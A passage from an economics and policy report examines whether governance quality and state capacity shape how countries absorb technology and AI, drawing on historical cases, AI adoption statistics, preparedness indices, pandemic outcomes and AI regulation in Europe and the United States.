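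Japan's government had to pay for the policies that helped the country absorb Western technology, and a land tax introduced in 1873 provided the money. By 1884, Japan collected about eight times as much tax per head as China. Copying Japan's education policy alone would have left China's government with almost no money for anything else. Japan's rulers also wanted Western technology, and in 1868 the new government made seeking knowledge "throughout the world" one of its founding aims. China's government had less money and was slower to embrace such a goal, and comparing only two countries can't show which difference mattered more.

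Japan's experience supports the claim that state capacity helps a country absorb technology, but not the claim that accountability does, because the small group of nobles who ruled in the emperor's name answered to very few of the people they taxed.

### Post offices and patents

The federal government of the nineteenth-century United States was small, but it reached further than its reputation suggests. Postmasters made up 69% of its civilian workforce in 1816 and 79% in 1841. In *State Capacity and American Technology*, Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson (2016) measured the state's presence in a county by the number of post offices there, and asked whether more post offices led to more patents.

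They had several reasons to expect this. Post offices spread news and ideas, and inventors could mail patent applications for free. A post office was also a sign that other parts of the state, such as courts and land registration, were within reach.

The main sample covered 935 counties in nine years between 1837 and 1899. The regression was

log(1 + patents) = Σ βⱼ log(1 + post offices, j periods earlier) + controls

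with controls for population, for permanent differences between counties and for changes that affected the whole country. The opening of a county's first post office went with 0.18 more patents in the long run, in a county that had none before. After Acemoglu and colleagues allowed counties to follow different paths depending on their literacy, slavery, farming and manufacturing, this fell to 0.05. Most of the increase came after a delay of a decade or more. Patents did not seem to bring post offices, since the number of post offices a county would have later did not predict its patents now.

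These effects are small, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim to have proved that post offices caused them. Politicians often opened offices ahead of commercial demand, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may have favoured places they expected to grow. Some of the extra patents could also be for inventions that people would have made without a post office but not patented. The study also measures invention, whereas absorption is mostly the use of other people's inventions, and a farming county could buy every new reaper and thresher without producing any patents.

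Other researchers use post offices in the same way. Geloso and Makovi (2020), in *State Capacity and the Post Office*, point out that in the underlying theory, powerful states promote growth only if something constrains them. The American counties all had the same federal constitution, so comparing them can't test that condition.

### Why governments hold technology back

A government may be able to spread a technology but prefer not to. Printing with movable type began in Europe around 1450, but the Ottoman government did not approve printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters, until 1729. Jewish printers were publishing in Istanbul by the end of the fifteenth century, so lack of access can't explain the delay. Nor can general hostility to foreign inventions, since the Ottomans quickly took up gunpowder and firearms.

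Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the difference by what each technology did to the sultan's income. People pay taxes more willingly to a ruler they consider legitimate, and Ottoman sultans got much of their legitimacy from religious authorities, whose influence printed books would have weakened. Suppose printing doubled what the economy produced but cut the share that the sultan could collect from 30% to 10%. He would lose a third of his revenue. In the model, revenue is

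R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

where S₀ is what the economy produces over and above its needs, β₀ sets the share that the ruler collects, θ is how productively people may use the technology (1 means not at all), and γ is its effect on the ruler's legitimacy. If γ is positive or only slightly negative, the ruler allows every use. If γ is more negative, he allows some uses and forbids others, and below −1 he bans the technology altogether.

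Firearms increased both production and the army's support for the Ottoman sultan. By 1450, European rulers relied less on the Church for legitimacy, so they had less to lose from printing. Scribes in Paris delayed the printing press there by only about 20 years. According to Coşgel and colleagues, the Ottomans changed their policy on printing in the eighteenth century because sultans had found other sources of support by then.

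This explains both decisions, but nobody can measure γ, and it is easy to choose a fitting value after the event. Historians also disagree about how far sultans banned printing and how far Ottoman readers simply preferred manuscripts. The delay does seem to have done harm. Research described in Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* found that by 1700 printing presses were much rarer in the Ottoman Empire than elsewhere in Europe, and linked this to lower levels of education later on.

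The internet put modern autocrats in a similar position, since it could make their economies grow but also help their opponents organise. Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, examined its spread in roughly 190 countries between 1991 and 2001. In 2000, an average of 12% of people were online in democracies and 2% in autocracies. Wealth explains only part of this gap, which also appeared among middle-income countries (6% and 2%) and rich ones (nearly 30% and 17%).

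Milner then looked at how internet use changed within each country as it became more or less democratic, controlling for income, population and the share of people living in cities. A rise of one point on a 21-point scale of democracy was associated with about 3% more users. If that applied across the whole scale, the most democratic countries would have almost twice as many users as the least democratic, though few countries moved nearly that far in ten years.

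Autocrats had many ways to slow the spread of the internet. Saudi Arabia routed traffic through a few access points that it could monitor, Cuba limited connections mainly to public institutions, and Jordan kept prices so high that fewer than 30,000 people were online in about 2000. An elected government could hardly have done the same without losing votes. But the delay was often temporary. China, one of the main examples of such restriction, now has more than a billion users, though the state still controls much of what they see.

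Earlier studies disagreed about how much politics mattered. Milner cites one in which the effect of democracy disappeared after controls for social and economic conditions, and another in which the rule of law was associated with more computers connected to the internet but not with more users. *ICT Use in the Developing World* (Chinn and Fairlie, 2006), which covers 161 countries from 1999 to 2004, addresses governance quality more directly. It found that computer and internet use was associated with better legal systems, as well as with income, education, telephone lines and banking. Legal quality therefore seems to matter alongside income, but well-run countries may differ from others in ways the study did not control for.

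Milner's results are about accountability more than state capacity. But capacity can slow a technology's spread as well as speed it up. Japan's government needed skilled staff to translate hundreds of technical books, and a government also needs skilled staff to filter a country's internet traffic.

Democracies also obstruct technology, usually to protect people whose living depends on an older one. Comin and Hobijn tested this in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), using 20 technologies in 23 mostly rich countries. If lobbying slows technology down, institutions that make lobbying easier should matter more for technologies with a close predecessor. Railways, for example, threatened canal owners, but nobody had made a living from anything much like the first telegraph. Comin and Hobijn found the predicted difference, and it was large. A cause that slowed every technology equally would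 not produce this pattern. Their data include few poor countries, so the study can't show how important lobbies are where the state is weak.

### Phones, mobile money and factories

Mobile phones are a clear example of a technology that spread without much help from the state. Somalia had no functioning central government after 1991, yet several companies competed to sell mobile service there. A phone company can put up its own masts, run them on its own generators and collect payment before each call, so it doesn't need courts to recover debts from customers.

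In 2007 the Kenyan company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a mobile money service that lets people send money by text message and withdraw cash from local shopkeepers. Corruption was widespread in Kenya, and most adults had no bank account. At the end of that year a disputed election led to violence that killed more than a thousand people, but M-Pesa kept growing, and within a few years most Kenyan households used it.

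The Kenyan state still helped. The central bank allowed Safaricom to launch M-Pesa without a banking licence, and customers registered with their national identity cards. In South Africa, which had stronger banks and stricter financial rules, M-Pesa attracted few users and closed in 2016. One reason is that far more South Africans already had bank accounts, so the service offered them less.

M-Pesa helped many of its users. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Suri and Jack (2016) compared households that gained many nearby M-Pesa agents with households that gained few. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2% of the total, out of poverty. Relatives could send money quickly after a bad harvest or an illness, and some women moved from farming into business. Agents may have opened where trade was already improving, which would make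 the estimate too high, and other economists have disputed it on similar grounds.

Mobile money did not transform Kenya's economy. Income per head grew by roughly 2% a year in the decade after the launch, which is respectable but far below the growth of Japan or South Korea during their industrialisation. Poor countries could adopt mobile money without reforming much else, so it left most of their other problems, such as bad roads and land disputes, unsolved.

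Evidence from manufacturing challenges the persistence view more seriously. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013), the economist Dani Rodrik compared labour productivity in the same manufacturing industries across 118 countries. Productivity grew faster in industries that started further behind, closing the gap by about 2.9% a year, a rate that would halve it in roughly 24 years. This pattern appeared without adjusting for the quality of a country's institutions, policies or schools. Whole economies showed no such pattern over the same period.

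Rodrik attributes the difference to manufacturing's share of employment, which is small in poor countries and grows slowly. A modern factory can bring in foreign machines and managers, run its own generator and sell to customers abroad, so it depends less than most businesses on the country around it. Bad government may do harm mainly by limiting the number of such factories.

Rodrik's data cover only formal firms, which are generally larger and better run. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi later used data on manufacturing as a whole in a smaller group of mostly poor countries and found no such convergence. If both results are right, the best firms catch up under almost any government, but small workshops do not. That would match the technology data, in which new machines now reach nearly every country quickly but spread much further in some than in others.

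### Which of these technologies AI resembles

How quickly a technology arrived has depended more on the type of technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies, taken alone, explain about 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries about 28%. This is partly because newer inventions spread faster. But the cases above also differ in who could profit from supplying what was missing. Safaricom could charge for every transfer its network carried, while no Japanese publisher could have charged for the existence of a standard word for "telegraph".

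An AI assistant on a phone is more like mobile money. A company can build it once and sell it in nearly every country, and the user needs only a device, a connection and perhaps a few dollars a month. A weak government would find it hard to prevent its spread and has little to contribute to it.

AI can also supply some of what Japan's government had to pay for. A mechanic who reads only Bengali can photograph a German manual, get a translation in seconds and ask about the parts they don't understand. For most of the nineteenth century, that would have taken a state institute and many years of work. This supports the reset model, because it removes an obstacle that only capable states used to overcome. But other obstacles remain, since Japan's mills also needed engineers, and a mechanic with a translated manual may still lack reliable electricity.

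The car, which was of relatively little use without good roads, is the closer comparison for AI in hospitals, courts and tax offices. One hospital alone can't create shared patient records or write the rules on liability. Every hospital would benefit from these, but none would benefit enough to provide them for everyone. The historical support for Ding's emphasis on spreading skills through the whole economy, and for the persistence view more generally, is strongest in cases like these.

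A well-run exporter in a badly governed country could use AI as productively as its competitors in Germany, much as the factories Rodrik studied did with earlier machines. But the country would gain little if only a few thousand people worked at such companies.

AI also has close predecessors in the people who now do the work. Doctors, lawyers and accountants are well organised, and in many countries the law reserves certain tasks for them. Comin and Hobijn's results suggest that these professions will slow the adoption of AI where they can influence legislators. A capable state enforces its licensing laws, so it might adopt AI in these professions later than a state where anyone can already give medical advice without a licence. Patients in the second state would get AI diagnosis sooner, but with less protection if the diagnosis was wrong.

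A chatbot that answers questions about politics threatens rulers who fear their own citizens, as printing and the early internet did. Facial recognition is more like firearms, because it strengthens the people who keep those rulers in power. China's police bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest. An unaccountable government might therefore be among the first to adopt AI for policing and among the last to let people use it freely.

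Cars and telephones had been in use for decades before it was clear how far behind some countries would stay. AI chatbots have been widely available only since late 2022, so counts of their users still mostly reflect how soon the technology reached each country.

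## Whether governance quality predicts who gains from AI so far

In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), differences in the work people do explain only part of this gap. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT, but jobs that AI could help with were only about three times as common there. The usage figures are estimated from web traffic and may exaggerate the gap, because one person with several devices can count as several users. They exclude people without internet access, so lack of access can't explain the gap. Better governance might explain some of it, but so might higher incomes, faster phones, steadier electricity or better support for the local language.

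### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, more than in any other country. Singapore came second with 61% and Norway third with 46%. Qatar had 38%. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had 28%, close to Denmark (29%), Finland (27%) and Jordan (27%).

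Denmark and Finland regularly score near the top of the world for effective government and control of corruption, yet AI use there was well below that in two Gulf monarchies whose people cannot vote their rulers out. Evidently people can use AI heavily without an accountable government. But the Emirates' government scores well for effectiveness and has promoted AI for years, and both monarchies are rich and have many young foreign workers. Jordan is harder to reconcile with the persistence view, because it is much poorer than Finland and scores much lower on governance.

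Anthropic, which makes the AI Claude, publishes a different measure: a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population. In 2025 this ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Across countries, 1% more income per head went with roughly 0.7% more use per person, so a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person. This pattern doesn't show how much of the difference is due to governance and how much to income.

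### Trust in government and acceptance of AI

People may be more willing to accept AI if they believe their government would protect them from its harms, and some surveys seem to support this. In 2025 Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, found that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Chinese respondents also reported far more trust in their government than Americans did. The Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians, but only 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, trusted their own country to regulate AI well.

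However, people in China may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust the government. Fast growth tends to raise trust in government, and it could also make people expect more from new technology.

Trust is also a poor predictor of AI use. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. But ChatGPT had spread much further in rich countries. Within Europe, Danes and Finns trust their governments more than the French and Spanish do, but Microsoft estimates that AI use is higher in France (44%) and Spain (42%) than in Denmark or Finland.

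Trust could matter more once people can't opt out of AI. Anyone who dislikes chatbots can ignore them, but a hospital that uses AI to read every scan needs its patients to accept it.

### What the preparedness indices measure

Much of the research on who will gain from AI relies on preparedness indices. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries as of 2023. For each indicator, such as broadband subscriptions per 100 people, the IMF puts countries on a scale from 0 to 1:

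score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where x is the country's figure, and the lowest and highest are those of any country. It averages the scores within each of four components, then averages the components.

| Component | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Phone and internet subscriptions, cost of access, secure servers, postal reliability, mobile payments, online public services |
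| Human capital and labour market | Schooling, science graduates, digital skills, flexible wages, retraining, social protection |
| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, AI publications and patents, bank credit, trade barriers, movement of capital and people |
| Regulation and ethics | How well the law adapts to digital business; government effectiveness together with voice and accountability |

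Governance in the narrow sense is one of two indicators in one of the index's four components. If the two indicators count equally, it makes up an eighth of the index. A country that went from the worst governance score in the world to the best would then gain only 0.125, just over a quarter of the gap between Nepal (0.35) and Singapore (0.80).

State capacity also affects the score through indicators of online services and social benefits, which a government needs capacity to provide. Other indicators mostly reflect wealth. So a high score may mean that a country is well governed, rich, well educated or open to trade, and the total doesn't show which. Several indicators are also based on opinion surveys, and the IMF advises against using the index to rank countries.

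Switching to another index doesn't help much, because the indices tend to agree. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, compared the IMF's index with four other measures, including a government readiness index from the consultancy Oxford Insights and the United Nations' index of digital government. A single common factor accounted for about 76% of the variation in the five measures. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of scores agree, was 0.93 out of 1, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two of them.

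Finding the same result on both the IMF's index and Oxford Insights' therefore adds little evidence beyond finding it on one. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also found that adopting a first national AI strategy had small and statistically uncertain effects on digital government and similar outcomes.

Some countries score higher on AI preparedness than their economies would suggest. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) predicted each country's score from the sophistication of its exports and research. Rwanda, Ghana, India, Viet Nam, China and Kazakhstan were among those that beat the prediction and also scored well for their income group. Such countries consistently stood out on regulation and ethics, among other components. But regulation counts toward the preparedness score, so this pattern can't show that better regulation leads to more use of AI. Several countries on the list also have few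 checks on their rulers.

Mandon's historical results give the persistence view more support. Of 67 possible predictors, life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among those most closely linked to preparedness in 2023. Countries with more revolutions and coups scored lower. The index clearly still reflects old differences between countries, but it is not yet known whether the gains from AI will too.

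### Growth estimates built on preparedness

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, looked for early effects on growth. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, studied 16 industries in 56 economies. If preparedness helps countries gain from AI, it should help most in industries where AI is most useful, such as finance and education, and least in farming and construction. Their regression was

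growthᵢⱼ = β(Pᵢ × Eⱼ) + γSᵢⱼ + λⱼ + τᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where i is a country and j an industry. P is the country's score on the IMF index, E is how exposed the industry's work is to AI, judged from American jobs, and S is the industry's earlier share of the economy. The term λ removes whatever affected an industry everywhere, and τ removes whatever affected a whole country.

Between 2022 and 2023, industries highly exposed to AI grew faster relative to little-exposed ones in countries that were better prepared for AI. One standard deviation more preparedness was associated with a difference of about two percentage points in relative growth. That is large for a technology most firms had barely begun to use. In rich countries, banks and software companies might have outgrown builders in 2023 for other reasons, such as rising interest rates. Adding income multiplied by exposure to the regression would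 help test this, but Gambacorta and colleagues did not do so. Controlling for industrial robots barely changed their result.

They also tested each component of the index separately. Regulation and ethics had the largest coefficient, at 3.1, but the others ranged from 2.5 to 2.9, and all had margins of error of more than 2.5 either way. These results therefore don't show whether governance matters more or less than broadband.

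Gambacorta and colleagues then estimated how much each country would gain if its preparedness rose by one standard deviation. Growth would rise least in Cambodia. It would rise by 0.6 percentage points more than that in the average advanced economy and by 0.4 points more in the average emerging economy. Because the estimate assumes the same improvement everywhere, the gap between advanced and emerging economies comes from their mix of industries. Luxembourg gains most because it has so many banks. Norway gains relatively little, regardless of the quality of its government, because so much of its economy is oil and other extraction.

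*Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-term simulation for 70 countries. If AI raised American productivity by 0.5% a year for a decade, output in advanced economies would rise by over two percentage points more than in emerging ones. Halving other countries' preparedness gap with the United States would cut that difference to less than one percentage point.

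The IMF's own model makes a similar forecast, and its assumptions are easier to separate from its results. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, set the boost to each region's productivity with the formula

boostᵢ = (Pᵢ × Eᵢ) / (P_b × E_b) × Aᵢ × boost_b

where b is a benchmark country, P and E are preparedness and exposure, and A is access to AI technology, which equals 1 if nothing restricts it. Low-income countries have an average preparedness of 0.35 and the United States has 0.77. In the sector that covers most services, exposure is 0.47 and 0.67. The formula therefore gives low-income countries about 32% of the American productivity boost in that sector before the model has calculated anything.

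The model also assumes the size of the gain from better governance. If a low-income country raised its governance indicator by 0.4, its preparedness would rise by about 0.05 and its productivity boost would grow by 14%, because the formula makes the boost proportional to preparedness. The model can't test whether the two are actually proportional.

The model calculates how these boosts spread through investment, prices and trade. In its optimistic version, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States, 4.4% higher in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% higher in China and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. In the cautious version, the gains are about a third as large. Low-income countries do better relative to the United States on output than on productivity, probably partly because trade passes some of the gains on to them. If restrictions halved the productivity boost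 in poorer countries other than China, the American gain would be more than three times theirs. Raising preparedness to the level of the best countries in each group narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

### What holds firms back

Surveys of firms are better evidence because they record what firms do with AI. The World Bank surveyed firms with at least five workers in the United States and six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Elwyn Davies and colleagues use these surveys in *Adopting Fast and Slow*, a background paper for the *World Development Report*.

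| Share of firms using AI in 2026 | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Agents or automated processes, all firms | 24% | 10% |
| Agents or automated processes, firms with 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

The gap is modest for chatbots and much larger for AI that works by itself. Even among Nigerian firms that keep most of their records by hand, 21% use AI, usually a chatbot on a phone. Firms that were already more capable, productive and innovative are more likely to use AI and to use it in advanced ways. Firms that don't use AI mainly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs.

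Management may help explain why some British firms adopt AI and others under the same government don't. *More than plug and play* (2026) found that better-managed British firms were more likely to adopt AI, but no more likely to adopt robots or specialised software. The quality of British government can't explain this difference, because it is the same for all of them. *Firm Data on AI*, which the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarises, found that about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI, but with little effect so far on jobs or productivity. (The American figure is much higher than the World Bank's, probably because the surveys asked different firms different questions.)

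Firms can also learn to use AI before the state improves. The World Bank describes a programme in Czechia that combined training, contact with other firms and a chance to try AI tools. The programme raised AI adoption by 26% and helped firms grow. In Kenya, an AI business adviser improved results for some small firms but not for the less profitable ones, which struggled to use it well. Firms with weak management may therefore need human support before they can benefit from AI.

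The Milken Institute's *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact* reports the strongest correlation between governance and AI use, at 0.85. It compared countries' scores for institutions with the share of businesses that had moved beyond basic uses of AI. The business figures came from surveys for Amazon Web Services, which sells AI. About a fifth of firms in Belgium, Ireland and Britain had moved beyond basic uses, compared with about a tenth in Greece and Poland. Among the institutional scores, transparency and public governance were most closely correlated with advanced use.

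But the chart covers only about 18 countries, and the regression leaves out income. The correlation that remains between AI use (U) and governance (G) at a given income (I) is

r(UG, given I) = (r_UG − r_UI × r_GI) / √((1 − r_UI²)(1 − r_GI²))

If income also had a correlation of 0.85 with both AI use and governance, the correlation between AI use and governance would be 0.46 after controlling for income. With 18 countries, that narrowly fails the usual test of statistical significance. Governance might well have a sizeable effect of its own, but a sample this small could easily miss it, or show a correlation this large by chance.

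Governance quality may affect AI use more among firms than among individuals, as a comparison of Denmark and Poland suggests. Microsoft estimates that about 29% of people in each country use AI. But according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 42% of Danish firms with ten or more workers used AI in 2025, compared with 8% of Polish ones. People can start using a chatbot almost anywhere, while a firm needs much more in place before it can reorganize its work around AI. Denmark is also considerably richer, and its firms adopted digital technology earlier, which may explain some of the gap.

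None of the cross-country estimates above controls for both income and firm capability, so the effect of governance apart from these two is still unknown. Controlling for either could also hide part of that effect.

### Whether missing complements will stop AI from leapfrogging

Mobile phones spread in places that had never had landlines, and in Kenya they made M-Pesa possible. Sceptics doubt that AI will repeat this, because more has to be in place before it is useful. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Around 60% of people there live within range of mobile internet but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, even a basic internet device costs about a month's income.

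Many places also lack the data that AI needs. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, only 5% kept digital patient records. One AI system for finding tuberculosis on X-rays detected only about a quarter of abnormal images in a South African study, although it had worked well elsewhere. Even accurate advice may not help if the clinic has no drugs, or if nobody knows how to reorganise the work. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile factories free consulting on management practices. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Most of the practices were already widely known, but the factories had not adopted them on their own.

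One reply is that demand for AI will create what is missing. If a village could earn far more with AI, someone would have good reason to sell it electricity. This has happened on a small scale, as when Kenyan companies sold solar panels on credit to families who wanted light and a way to charge their phones. But electricity has been useful for about 140 years without reaching everyone, and gaps are harder to fill when there are several of them. Suppose the benefit of an AI tool is proportional to

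power × connection × skills

and a village has half of what it needs of each. It gets 12.5% of the possible benefit. A company that fixes the electricity raises this only to 25%, though fixing all three would raise it to 100%. No single company may find its part worth paying for, and a capable government could coordinate the rest. This is one of the better reasons to expect governance to matter for absorption.

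Another response is to build AI that needs less computing power and connectivity, which the World Bank calls "small AI". Between 2022 and 2024, the size of the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to 3.8 billion. A model of the smaller size can run on a phone without an internet connection. Nuru, an app that works offline, diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf more accurately than agricultural advisers do. In India, an app that analyses the sound of coughs correctly flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis. In a randomised trial in Ghana, a maths tutor that works by text message raised scores by the equivalent of roughly a year of learning, at a running cost of about $5 per student.

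These tools work around missing electricity, internet access and teachers, but someone whose cough the app flags still needs a laboratory test and months of medicine. The World Bank's most hopeful forecast, in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutional quality.

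### From today's tools to transformative AI

The BIS growth data end in 2023, when most businesses using AI had little more than chatbots. People using a chatbot have to ask good questions, notice mistakes and act on the answers. More capable AI could do much of this itself. It might digitise a clinic's paper files or run a small firm's accounts from start to finish. Weak management would then be less of an obstacle, which would favour the reset model.

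So far, though, the gap between American and developing-country firms is wider for agents than for chatbots, which suggests the gap may persist. Firms may need to be better organised and keep better records before they can hand work over to AI. Or the gap may be wider because agents are newer, in which case poorer countries could catch up as prices fall. Surveys repeated over several years could separate these explanations, especially if they compared countries with similar incomes but different governance quality.

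User counts also don't show who owns the AI. If half the workers in a country use AI from an American company, some of the benefit goes to them and their employers, and some leaves the country as fees and profits. If AI replaces workers instead of helping them, as Drago and Laine expect, the outflow could be much larger, and a country with very high use could keep little of the gain.

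## Whether capable and trusted states regulate and respond to shocks better

The Covid-19 pandemic is the only recent case in which nearly every government faced the same new danger at about the same time. That makes it a test of whether capable governments handle new dangers better, though a virus is a poor model for AI in many ways. In the first 21 months, the countries that experts rated best prepared for a pandemic did not clearly have fewer infections or deaths, once researchers allowed for income, climate and age. How much people trusted their government and one another was a better predictor of how countries fared.

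### What the preparedness scores missed

Governments could consult two main ratings of countries' preparedness for outbreaks. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 in West Africa, the World Health Organization began voluntary evaluations of countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Global Health Security Index scored countries on similar abilities, and in 2019 the United States came first.

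*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared both ratings with infections per person and the share of infected people who died, using data from 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. Infections per person depend on slowing the spread of the virus, while the share who died depends more on medical care and on people's age and prior health.

They first removed the effects of conditions that governments mostly can't change quickly. For infections, these were the season, income per head, population density, the share of people living at low altitude and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses. For deaths, they included age, weight, smoking, air pollution and lung disease. Then they tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time:

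log(outcomeᵢ) = α + β log(Xᵢ) + εᵢ

where i is a country and X is one of the measures. With 28 tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two false positives by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

Neither preparedness rating was linked to either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but had low adjusted rates of infection and death. Electoral democracy, state fragility and the World Bank's score for government effectiveness also made no significant difference. Less corrupt countries had somewhat fewer infections.

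The links with trust were larger. The world would have had about 13% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes did, assuming that trust caused the difference. The same calculation for trust in other people gives 40% fewer, with a margin of error from 24% to 51%. Among richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, those with higher trust also had higher vaccination rates. People may be more willing to wear a mask or stay at home if they expect their neighbours to do the same. However, trust was not significantly linked to the share of infected people who died.

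These results depend on estimates, because countries that did little testing missed most of their infections. Bollyky and colleagues used a model that combined reported cases, hospital counts, deaths and antibody surveys, and filled large gaps where records were poor. Their estimates ranged from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan. The link with trust still held in nearly all the alternative analyses they ran.

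The researchers adjusted for age, which explained about 47% of the variation in the share of infected people who died. That share was over 30 times higher in Portugal than in Singapore. A simple comparison of death rates would make countries with many old people look badly governed.

It is harder to tell whether trust itself made the difference. People trust one another less in unequal and corrupt countries, and testing each measure separately can't show which of these mattered. Some of the trust surveys took place during the pandemic, so a government that handled it well may have earned trust by doing so. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Government effectiveness may also matter more than its weak result suggests, because Bollyky and colleagues had already adjusted for income, which can hide part of the benefit of good government. Their threshold was also strict,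 so a measure could miss it and still have some effect.

A later study found more support for the ratings, at least at first sight. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths in 59 countries with the number that trends from 2015 to 2019 would predict:

excess mortality = (actual deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

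Excess mortality doesn't depend on doctors having identified Covid-19 correctly, and comparing a country with its own past partly accounts for age. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower excess mortality. But when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Advanced economies scored 58 out of 100 on average and emerging ones 47, so a high score may mostly have reflected a country's wealth.

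After Jang and colleagues controlled for this difference, higher scores on two of the index's six parts were still associated with lower excess mortality in 2021. These were early detection of outbreaks and "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability and effective government. This gives the persistence view some support. However, the scores date from 2021, when the pandemic was well under way, and the sample leaves out many weak states because it includes only countries with complete monthly death records.

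Bollyky and colleagues think the ratings failed because they don't account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. A president can ignore the findings of even excellent laboratories. The ratings' designers meant them to reveal gaps that needed funding, not to predict which countries would do well. AI preparedness scores may be equally poor at predicting how a government will behave in a crisis.

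### Rules on paper and rules in force

A government can publish principles for AI in a few months, but it needs money, staff and legal powers to make companies follow them. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* presents the 2026 edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI, which tries to distinguish adopting rules from enforcing them. The centre, a South African think tank, hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on rules about AI and human rights, and on whether governments had put them into practice. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025.

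| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Average number of topics that a country's rules cover | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of rules that are not binding | 42% | 78% |

The experts found evidence of implementation for 55% of the rules in place across all countries, and for 45% of those in the Global South. These figures probably overstate enforcement, because a budget, a training programme or a public consultation can count as implementation even if the government has never investigated a company.

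African governments had acted on about 66% of their policies on work and skills, but on only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. One possible reason is that restrictions on AI create opponents, unlike training courses, which benefit nearly everyone involved. Restrictions also require more expertise. The World Bank warns that some officials depend on AI companies to explain the technology, and those officials will find it hard to prove that a company has broken a rule.

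The ranking doesn't follow state capacity closely. Norway comes first, but Singapore scores 45, behind the Kyrgyz Republic with 52 and roughly level with Nigeria. Singapore could almost certainly enforce a rule on AI better than either. Countries score higher on the index for adopting human rights protections and involving civil society, which are closer to accountability than to capacity.

Governments also regulate others' use of AI more strictly than their own. About 58% of countries have some AI transparency rule, but only 18% require the government to disclose the algorithms it uses. The experts found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries.

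### Europe's slow enforcement

The European Union has the most extensive binding law on AI, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026.

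In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show they complied were not ready. Without those standards, regulators would find it hard to fine companies for breaking the rules.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities are responsible for enforcing most of the other rules. Member states had to appoint these authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline, including Germany, even though it ranks sixth in the Global Index. Its civil service is able to set up a regulator, but parliament first had to pass a law, which an early election had delayed.

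Europe's experience suggests that a union of mostly capable states can still be slow to regulate. Some of the delay comes from giving companies, parliaments and 27 governments a say, which may improve the rules. Delay becomes a bigger problem as AI advances faster, because officials may finish a standard for systems that companies have already replaced.

### Quick action in the United States

The American government has acted much faster, with far less law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July.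 OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

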